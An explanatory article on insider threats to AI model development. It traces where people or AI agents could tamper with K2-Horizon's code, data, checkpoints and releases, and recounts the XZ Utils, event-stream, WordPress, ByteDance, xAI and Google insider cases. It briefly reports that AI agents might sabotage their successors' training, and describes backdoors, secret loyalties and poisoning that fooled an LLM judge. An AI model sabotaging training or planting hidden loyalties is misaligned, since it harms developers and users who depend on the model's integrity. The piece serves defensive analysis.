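# Vetting contributors and insiders in AI development: lessons from open-source software

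## Who can change an AI model

Vetting, in software and AI development, means deciding whom to trust with the power to change a system, and noticing when that trust was a mistake. Many people and companies contribute to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers write the code that trains it, companies sell data for it to learn from, and volunteers maintain free software that the code needs to run. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, now do some of this work too. Vetting matters for AI because all of these contributors have some legitimate way to change how the finished model behaves.

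An insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access who uses it to do harm. Open-source projects, which publish their code and take improvements from strangers, have dealt with this problem for decades, not always successfully. One attacker spent more than two years earning trust in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, before abusing that trust. AI developers have the same problem, but with more places where someone could interfere.

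### From source code to release

K2-Horizon is a family of six language models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It is a convenient example to follow because the team published nearly everything, including the training data and 17 code repositories. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team built the models.

A repository is a folder of files that keeps a history of every change, and each recorded change is called a commit. If an engineer lowers the learning rate setting from 0.0004 to 0.0003, the commit shows the old line, the new line, the date and a name. Someone without commit rights, which are permission to change the official code directly, can submit a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. For example, a student who notices that a script skips the last file in every folder might submit a two-line fix. A maintainer,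 who can accept changes or publish releases, then decides whether to accept it. Maintainers often have commit rights too, but whether they need anyone else's approval depends on the project.

Much of the code that trains a model sits outside the developer's own repositories. The K2 Team's training framework uses PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, to spread a model over many processors. PyTorch is a dependency, meaning outside software that a project needs in order to run. Its maintainers could change a K2 training run without touching K2's code, provided the team installed their new version. The K2 Team also used spaCy, a smaller library for text analysis, to count words and names in web documents, and then added questions and answers about those counts to the training text. A bad change to spaCy at that point would have put wrong answers into the training text.

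Still more people could influence a model through its training data. K2-Horizon's natural text came from web crawls, Wikipedia, programmers' forums, court opinions and many other sources, so anyone who could edit a page before a crawler copied it had a small chance of affecting the model. To decide what to keep, engineers scored 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic quality classifiers and ranked each document by its highest score. A person who tampered with only one classifier could therefore have lifted chosen documents into the top tier.

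About 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of K2-Horizon's training text were synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. For mathematics and code, the K2 Team mostly used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It seeded the programming tasks with 1,304 algorithms from two public repositories, whose contributors probably did not know they were helping to train a model. The team did not check most of the results. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. The team argues that a wrong step is one bad label among thousands of good ones. That seems reasonable for accidental errors, which push the model in different directions, but an attacker's errors would all push it in the same direction. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that a compromised model could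 pass secret loyalties to its successors through the synthetic data it produces. By that reasoning, staff at Alibaba and OpenAI could also have altered K2-Horizon.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. K2's flagship model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. About every 250 steps, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

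Infrastructure engineers have a lot of power during pretraining because they decide which saved version of the model to continue from. While pretraining its flagship model, the K2 Team went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, until going back to an earlier one got it past the problem. The team deliberately leaves these decisions to an engineer. This is sensible, but it makes restarting from an older file routine, and someone with access to the storage could in principle replace that file with an altered one first. Small teams have fewer people who might notice. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the open lab Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with just one person keeping the run going on most days, although it did so in public view.

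Later training, or post-training, improves particular skills. The K2 Team trained five specialised copies of its flagship by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic verifier scores each attempt and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The team then merged the five copies into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on worked demonstrations. The person who writes the verifier decides what counts as success, and anyone who supplies one of the five copies contributes directly to the final weights.

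Many developers also pay outside workers for demonstrations and ratings. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) observe that the people who do this fine-tuning tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. A developer may therefore know very little about people who shape its product, though their low pay is no evidence of bad intent. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because they expect poisoned data from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

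Finally, the K2 Team uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It also published 23 quantized builds, which are smaller versions with more coarsely rounded weights that fit on cheaper machines. The versions for Apple computers were released through a separate account, mlx-community, and come with their own code. Each conversion gives the people doing it another chance to change the model, for better or worse.

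A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, can reveal changes at this point. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Altering a single weight changes a model's fingerprint just as thoroughly. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer fingerprinted, but not that the file was sound to begin with. Hashes are less useful during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change so often that there is no stable fingerprint to compare against.

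Executives rarely touch any of these files, but they can give orders to people who do. Banerjee and Aarne single them out because senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. Junior engineers, by contrast, have hands-on access and little visibility.

AI agents could be involved at almost any stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotage of their successors' training among the risks of using models inside a company. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from a model with privileged access is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. The paper focuses on government agencies and cautions that misbehaviour in contrived tests may not recur in real use. Most of the official definitions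 it reviews refer only to persons. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new AI material deals with people using AI to deceive, so it largely leaves out AI agents as insiders.

### Theft and tampering

Security specialists separate attacks on secrecy, such as stealing a copy of a model's weights while leaving the original unchanged, from attacks on integrity, which alter the original without permission. An insider can do either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, notes that people with legitimate access can steal weights or poison a training set without the elaborate intrusions that outsiders need.

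Theft has had more attention. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing the weights of a leading model. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND left out data poisoning because its study was about theft. It considered training data harder to secure than weights because developers scrape or buy so much of it.

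Some good defences against theft do little against tampering. The weights of a leading model are so large that monitoring has a fair chance of detecting anyone copying them, and most staff can do their jobs through an interface that doesn't give them the full file. Tampering doesn't require a large transfer, and changing one line of code or adding a small batch of training documents may be enough (250 sufficed in an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite).

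Tampering is the main concern here. It is close to the only concern for an open-weight model such as K2-Horizon, because anyone can download the trained parameters and so nobody needs to steal them. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. But the people who download the model still depend on everyone who could have altered it before it reached them.

### Sabotage and subversion

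Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by what it does to the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, preferably with no visible loss of quality.

Subversion varies in severity. A model might consistently favour one government's views, which testers can discover by asking it enough political questions. It might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code except in files that mention a particular defence contractor. The worst case that Banerjee and Aarne describe is a secret loyalty, where a capable model acts in the attacker's interest across many situations without needing a trigger.

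They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because developers run benchmark tests and log the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. The K2 Team's records cast some doubt on this. The loss jumped abnormally 376 times during the flagship's pretraining, including jumps in stretches of training that the team later discarded, and the team treats these jumps as ordinary instability. While the team was training its 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points and recovered by the next test, with no jump in the loss. A developer would probably notice the effects of serious sabotage but might well mistake them for ordinary instability.

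Banerjee and Aarne also leave out bugs planted in training software to slow a developer down, though they find such attacks quite plausible. Anyone deciding whom to trust with commit rights has to worry about these attacks too.

### Why poisoned data is harder to find than bad code

In ordinary software, a malicious change is written in the code. For example, an attacker might add a line to a login program that makes it accept any password from the user "eve". A clever attacker will disguise the line, and reviewers may overlook it, but once someone finds it, they can read it, trace it to a commit and delete it.

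A trained model's weights do not record which documents shaped them. Each training example changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later examples change the same weights again. K2's flagship has 379 billion parameters, and an engineer cannot open the file and read an instruction to obey some trigger. Deleting a poisoned document after training removes it from the dataset but does not change the weights.

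Even reading the training documents may not reveal tampering. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples, although researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They add that examining a model's internal workings can often expose backdoors that questioning the model misses. But a project that is good at code review cannot assume it will also be good at finding poisoned data or backdoors.

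### Four kinds of insider problem

A bad commit under a trusted name can have very different explanations, and the right defence depends on which one is true.

A patient insider does honest work for months or years to gain access, then abuses it. Checking their past contributions is not much use, since that work was good. Rules that also bind trusted people are more promising. Under two-person review, for example, no change takes effect until a second authorised person has approved it. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. It's unclear how far this applies to open-source projects, where a stranger can often start contributing under an invented name without an interview. Martin and Mercer also warn that the most skilled insiders may never be discovered, so the known cases are a skewed sample.

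An attacker who hijacks an account uses an honest person's login. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, in comments to Security Magazine, separates compromised insiders from malicious and negligent ones. The distinction is useful because checking the account holder's character would not prevent a hijacking. The project needs strong login protection, such as a physical security key, and a quick way to cancel stolen credentials.

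Aggrieved employees usually joined in good faith. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes people who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or over being fired. A manager may notice the warning signs before any security tool detects them. It is important to remove access promptly when someone leaves, and also to trim it earlier, because employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, as Martin and Mercer note.

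A careless employee means no harm and so falls outside the definition of an insider given above, but CISA also counts unwitting harm, which can be just as bad. An engineer might restart a run with the wrong version of a dataset, or leave a password in a public repository, where an attacker could find it and hijack the account. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know the rule and ignore it, from accidents. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a short research overview, recommends better training or procedures to prevent accidents and better engagement of workers to prevent negligence.

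These can overlap in real cases. An aggrieved employee may accept outside help, and Martin and Mercer believe that insiders could do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. How much damage any of them could do depends on what they can access.

| Asset | Who can change it | What a bad change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Researchers, engineers, maintainers, AI agents | Slow or spoil training, or load altered data |
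| Dependencies | Maintainers of outside libraries | Run an attacker's code inside the developer's systems |
| Web data | Authors of web pages, crawl operators, data engineers | Plant a bias or a backdoor |
| Synthetic and purchased data | Makers of the models that write it, data vendors and their workers, the developer's staff | Plant a backdoor with more precise aim |
| Verifiers and post-training settings | Researchers, AI agents | Reward behaviour that the developer does not want |
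| Checkpoints | Infrastructure engineers, storage administrators | Replace the model with an altered copy |
| Released weights | Release maintainers, people who convert the files, hosting staff | Deliver a tampered model to everyone who downloads it |
| Access and approval rules | Executives, security administrators | Switch off the checks that protect everything else |

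## How patient attackers gained trust in open-source projects

The best-documented patient insider, who may have been one person or a team, used the name Jia Tan. Between October 2021 and March 2024, Jia Tan went from sending small fixes to XZ Utils to publishing its releases, and then planted a backdoor that could have given the attacker access to many Linux servers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and commits.

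### Earning a place at XZ Utils

Most Linux systems depend on XZ Utils to compress files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and by 2021 he was maintaining the project alone. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that there was little development before the attacker, using the name Jia Tan, arrived. The project's chat channel had around ten active members. XZ was an attractive target because an attacker had to win over only one maintainer.

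Jia Tan's first patch, sent on 29 October 2021, added a file of text-editor settings. Later patches fixed real problems, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* counts over 500 patches to several projects, going back to early 2022, so anyone who looked up the account would have seen an ordinary, productive developer.

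That April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the XZ mailing list that Collin was taking too long over Jia Tan's work. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. In May, someone else called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

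The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then argued that Collin should hand over part of the work because of his illness. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

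Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, false identities that pose as independent people. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that some of the accounts' encryption keys were created on the day of their first post or a few days before. The key dates aren't conclusive, because users can generate new keys for an old account. Cox believes the pressure worked, but it may only have hurried Collin along, because he had suggested a bigger role for Jia Tan before either account publicly demanded a new maintainer.

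Jia Tan then gained more power over the project in small steps. They joined its organisation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in October 2022. A month later, bug reports began going to them as well as to Collin. By 30 December they were committing code directly, 14 months after their first patch. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, where they controlled it. Each step relieved Collin of a chore, and none would have looked strange coming from an honest volunteer.

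### Weakened tests and a hidden payload

Google runs a free service called OSS-Fuzz that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find bugs. In March 2023, Jia Tan changed XZ's settings there to receive the bug reports.

In June, a little-known account named Hans Jansen contributed code that used ifunc, a feature for selecting between versions of a function as a program starts. It can be used, for example, to run a faster checksum routine on newer processors. Jansen's change offered a small gain in speed, but it also let code inside XZ run early enough to interfere with other functions in the same program. In July, Jia Tan switched ifunc off in Google's OSS-Fuzz tests, saying that it clashed with a tool for finding memory errors. Cox acknowledges that this could have been innocent, but it meant the tests no longer covered the feature that the backdoor later used.

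On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid the backdoor in a few test files in the XZ repository. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to check that it handles them properly. According to XZ's notes, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of these files by hand, and there was no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer who opened one and saw gibberish would have had no reason to worry. AI repositories often contain many more unreadable files, such as weights and processed datasets, so the same trick would probably be easier there.

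### Why the release archive mattered

The test files did nothing unless the hidden code was unpacked and added to XZ during compilation. Jia Tan put the instructions for doing this in the release archive, the bundle of files that a maintainer publishes for each new version. Debian and other Linux distributions, which assemble free software into complete operating systems, built XZ from that archive rather than from the repository.

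A release archive doesn't have to match the project's repository. XZ used Autotools, a set of build tools that adds extra scripts when a maintainer packages a release. Anyone who compared XZ's archive with its repository would therefore have expected to find extra files, one of which Jia Tan had altered. A developer quoted in *Sourceware mitigating and preventing the next xz-backdoor* (Eigler, 2024) points out that with newer tools the archive is just a snapshot of the repository.

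When a distribution compiled version 5.6.0, the altered file pulled a script out of the test data. The script checked that the build was for a common type of processor and was producing a Debian or Red Hat style package. If so, it inserted the backdoor into liblzma, the part of XZ that other programs load. Anyone who compiled XZ from the repository instead would have got a clean copy.

Collin's own account, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the bad archives and that the trigger never appeared in the repository. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would not have helped. Two-person review of commits would have missed the trigger, though a second reviewer might have asked about the test files. Reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a program matches its source, could have helped only if they started from the repository rather than Jia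 Tan's archive. Tampering is harder to detect in open-weight models because nobody can read the weights.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which starts and stops services, and systemd's library loaded XZ's library, liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check digital signatures. An attacker with the right private key could then run commands on a server without logging in.

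### Discovery through a slow login

The attack ran into trouble almost immediately. On 29 February, a developer trimming systemd's dependencies proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the backdoor. A few days later Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, began reporting problems with XZ on Red Hat's systems, caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a fake fix, then replaced the test files with corrected versions and gave a plausible reason for the change. Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained the repaired backdoor.

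Jansen reappeared after nine months to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts backed the request. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, objected to anyone but the usual maintainer making such a large update, and asked whether that maintainer was well. One of the unknown accounts replied that Debian should stop having a "policy debate" and fix the bug. Debian updated on 27 March.

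Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, had meanwhile noticed Valgrind errors and logins that used a lot of processor time on some Debian test systems. He first suspected Debian's package, but traced the problem to XZ itself. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The delay came from the backdoor searching through tables of function names in memory, and if that search had been faster, Freund would have had no slow login to investigate.

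He warned Debian on 28 March and the public the next day, less than five weeks after the first bad release. Most distributions that had adopted a bad release had done so only in pre-release versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

### Eight malicious commits

Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events from GitHub. They labelled the emails, code reviews and discussions by hand, used software to classify 91,263 lines of changes, and checked 62 email addresses against a database of data breaches. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Collin also says he would have had to drop eight commits to purge the malicious files. The eight do not include Jansen's ifunc code, whose purpose is still unclear.

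Most of Jia Tan's contribution was documentation and translation. Work like this keeps an account active and rarely gets close scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied from other projects, because the translations covered so many languages. They expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to build. That seems right, and one operator could probably now maintain several such identities at once.

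Probably no one could have identified Jia Tan as an attacker from this record in advance. Przymus and Durieux mention rapid changes in expertise and an unusual investment of time as possible signs, but concede that skilled, enthusiastic newcomers look much the same. Industry participants at the meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) found it very hard to judge intent from a single commit and suggested also looking at the contributor's history, but Jia Tan's history would have been reassuring. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tried to automate a search for similar behaviour in other projects.

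The public record also omits much of how Jia Tan gained Collin's trust. Collin mentioned several times that Jia Tan was helping him off the mailing list, and Przymus and Durieux had no access to private conversations. They studied a single attack and acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias.

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the attack, that nobody may ever do so. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept in 2024 that there was no indication whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible. Some people have looked for clues in the timestamps on Jia Tan's commits, but this evidence is weak. An exchange in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Bachmeyer, 2024) begins with another developer admitting a mistake in his own timestamp analysis.

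Securelist notes that the malicious commits came at unusual hours for the account. A second person may have used it, or Jia Tan may have been in a hurry. Securelist also considers whether Jia Tan was an honest maintainer until early 2024, when a small team manipulated them into sabotage. In that case, vetting at the start would have caught nothing. But Kumar and Ens would then have appeared by coincidence, which is hard to believe. Freund thought it less likely that someone had hijacked the account, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

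### A stranger takes over event-stream

In 2018, an attacker had needed far less patience to gain control of event-stream, a package on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. 3,931 other packages depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages and had moved on from this one. A user called right9ctrl emailed him to say that he wanted to maintain it, "so I gave it to him", Tarr said, according to eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*.

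In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) said that he had shared publishing rights before and that this was common practice. He had written the package for fun, and he said that once the fun stops, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He suggested that companies either pay maintainers or help maintain the code they use. It's hard to blame him much, since thousands of projects relied on his judgement of strangers and none had offered to help with it.

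Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) describes what happened next. In early September, right9ctrl made a few harmless changes. On 9 September they added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which was also harmless at the time, and published event-stream 3.3.6. A week later they removed flatmap-stream from the code and released version 4.0.0, so the latest version looked clean. On 5 October, a malicious update to flatmap-stream appeared on npm. New installations of event-stream 3.3.6 fetched it automatically, and reviewing event-stream's own code would not have revealed it.

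The payload was in a file disguised as test data, as in XZ. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code tried to decrypt itself using the description of the software that loaded it. This worked only with "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of an app called Copay, so the payload had no effect in any other program. Inside Copay, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their private keys. Copay confirmed it had shipped the malicious code in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

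The attack was discovered because it used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a warning in nodemon, a popular tool for developers. A user reported the warning on 29 October, but another developer only suspected an attack three weeks later. npm removed the package on 26 November. Snyk counted 8 million downloads by then. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives a rough estimate of over 12 million and classifies the attack as a case of a malicious maintainer.

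Cox describes the XZ attack as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, but the event-stream attack has a good claim to being an earlier one. Both attackers did legitimate work, took over duties that a tired maintainer was glad to give up, and only then added malicious code. The main difference is the social pressure on XZ's maintainer, Collin, who faced months of complaints. Tarr handed over event-stream after just a polite offer.

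### Failed takeovers and purchased trust

Other projects noticed similar approaches soon after the XZ attack became public. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, describe a series of similar emails, sent under different names, to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects. The senders urged the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and to make them maintainers, although they had done little work on it. The foundation gave them no access. It saw the same pattern in two JavaScript projects that it did not host, and alerted their leaders and CISA.

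These approaches were much cruder than Jia Tan's. Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs such as strangers who vouch for each other, false urgency and files that nobody can read. A maintainer could use the list to catch an impatient attacker, but Jia Tan had four patches accepted before anyone complained on their behalf. It is also not certain that the senders were attackers. The alert came out 17 days after Freund's disclosure, when any pushy volunteer would have looked suspicious.

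No confirmed repeat of the XZ pattern appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. One attacker, however, bought control of existing software instead of earning it through honest work. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that someone paid a six-figure sum for a collection of website add-ons with 400,000 installations. The buyer's first commit added a backdoor, which lay dormant for eight months before it began inserting spam into websites in April 2026. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* adds that only Google's crawler could see the spam, and that WordPress had no process for reviewing changes of ownership.

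*Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, from anchor.host, began with a warning on a client's website, a week after its author had written about another plugin that turned malicious under a new owner. The buyer of the 30 plugins waited but, unlike the XZ attacker, did nothing to earn trust. The case shows that checking a maintainer once is not enough, because the maintainer can sell the project.

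Hijacked accounts are a separate problem. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) explains that they had tricked an honest maintainer into installing software that stole the maintainer's credentials. The attackers had to deceive the maintainer only once, and did not have to contribute any useful work first.

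| Case | Access gained | Time taken | Missed signal | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Commit and release rights | 14 months to direct commits, 28 to the backdoor | Supporters with no history, an altered release archive, Valgrind errors | An engineer investigated slow logins |
| event-stream, 2018 | Commit and publishing rights | About a month from first commits to payload | A new maintainer adding a little-known dependency | A user reported an odd warning |
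| OpenJS attempts, 2024 | None | Unknown | None, as staff noticed the pattern | Similar emails under different names |
| WordPress plugins, 2025–26 | Full ownership | None, as the first commit was malicious | The sale itself | WordPress.org warned site owners |

### How common are patient insiders?

Nobody can give a reliable rate for this kind of attack, because the known cases are only a minimum. The XZ and event-stream attacks were both discovered because the malicious code had a side effect that someone happened to investigate. An attacker who tested their code more carefully might still have access today.

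Counts of other attacks do not help much. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers published a total of 41 malicious releases of 15 packages on npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. But the study selected cases in which someone had stolen a maintainer's credentials or publishing token, so it can't show whether hijackings are more common than patient insiders. Some cases may also be misclassified, because a patient insider who gets caught can claim that someone stole their password.

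An attacker could also leave an ordinary-looking bug instead of writing a backdoor. If Jia Tan had used their position to do this in XZ and then exploited the bug quietly, anyone who found it would probably have fixed it and thanked Jia Tan for their years of work.

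## What insiders have done at AI companies

The publicly known insider cases at AI companies are not much like the XZ attack. Most involve theft, a grievance or a change that nobody reviewed properly. The case closest to tampering with a model happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

### Alleged sabotage of training at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 but confirmed the dismissal only in October, after anonymous accusations had spread on Chinese social media. In a statement that Futurism quotes in translation, the company accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It said its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected. Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*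 that ByteDance also said he had no experience at its AI Lab.

The anonymous accounts made much more serious claims. Some said a trainee injected code into a group of GPUs, the processors that train models, and changed their settings, causing up to $10 million in damage. Others said he attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". One commenter claimed the sabotage lasted several months and wasted all the team's research from that time. ByteDance called the reported losses, and the figure of more than 8,000 GPUs, "seriously exaggerated".

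In late 2024, Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance was suing the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). They relied on the state-owned *Legal Weekly*, which cited an internal memo accusing Tian of manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. Tian did not immediately respond to Reuters. The size of the claim gives some support to ByteDance's denial of the rumoured $10 million figure, since a company seeking damages has a reason to ask for as much as it can, and ByteDance asked for about a ninth of that amount. But it may have claimed only what it could prove. No ruling appears to have become public, so the sabotage remains an allegation.

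ByteDance's statement gave no motive, but unconfirmed reports in Chinese media blamed a dispute over computing resources. Checking Tian's record would probably not have helped. He was reportedly a postgraduate at Peking University, and a paper he led won a best paper award that December at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The claim that the sabotage lasted for months is unproven but plausible. Research teams expect most of their ideas to fail. If someone quietly changed the learning rate in code shared by a whole team, each failed run would look like the result of another bad idea, and the researchers might drop a good method without suspecting a colleague. Sabotage could also be mistaken for ordinary training instabilities, such as those the K2 Team recorded.

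### Prompt changes at xAI

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model and affects every user at once. In 2025, two unauthorised changes were made to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company removed it after users complained.

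The second change, on 14 May, was stranger. Grok began telling people on the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had circumvented its review process. It did not publicly name the person or explain the motive, so outsiders can't tell whether this was malice, misplaced zeal or even a hijacked account. (Grok's antisemitic posts that July were a separate matter, which xAI blamed on an update of its own.)

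xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok around the clock and to publish its prompts on GitHub. Publication is useful, but it has the same weakness as the XZ release archive, because the public copy need not match the one in use. In February, users had read the real instructions by getting Grok to reveal them.

Both changes were easy to spot and easy to undo. If the May prompt had told Grok to describe one phone manufacturer slightly more favorably, it might have lasted for months. Even then, xAI could have fixed the problem by deleting a sentence, which is not possible with a backdoor in a model's weights. The Grok cases are therefore mainly evidence of weak change control. Controls on xAI's training code may have been weak too, but neither incident shows that they were.

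### Theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, software and AI models there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the 2024 indictment. Prosecutors said that he began copying files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He allegedly pasted their contents into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. This evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which is meant to stop confidential material from leaving the network.

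The evidence at trial covered more than two thousand pages describing Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train large models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding had discussed a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

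Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023 after learning that he had presented his company to investors in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said a former intern had swiped Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was away, so the entry records made him appear to be at work. The uploads in the indictment had ended in May 2023, months before Google locked him out.

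Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected its secrets properly, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files. The jury convicted him anyway. Even if only one person in 10,000 were willing to steal, a group of 160,000 would include 16 such people, and screening would be unlikely to find them all. Giving fewer people access would do more to prevent theft. A company that is careless about who can read its files could still tightly control who can change them.

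In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts in August, finding insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the theft verdicts, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

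Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

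Ding appears to have worked honestly for three years before the thefts, which began around the time a Chinese company was recruiting him. Nothing public suggests that he joined Google in order to steal. He fits the pattern Martin and Mercer describe, in which most known insiders turn after they are hired, and a background check in 2019 would have found nothing.

### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has ruled on whether he did it.

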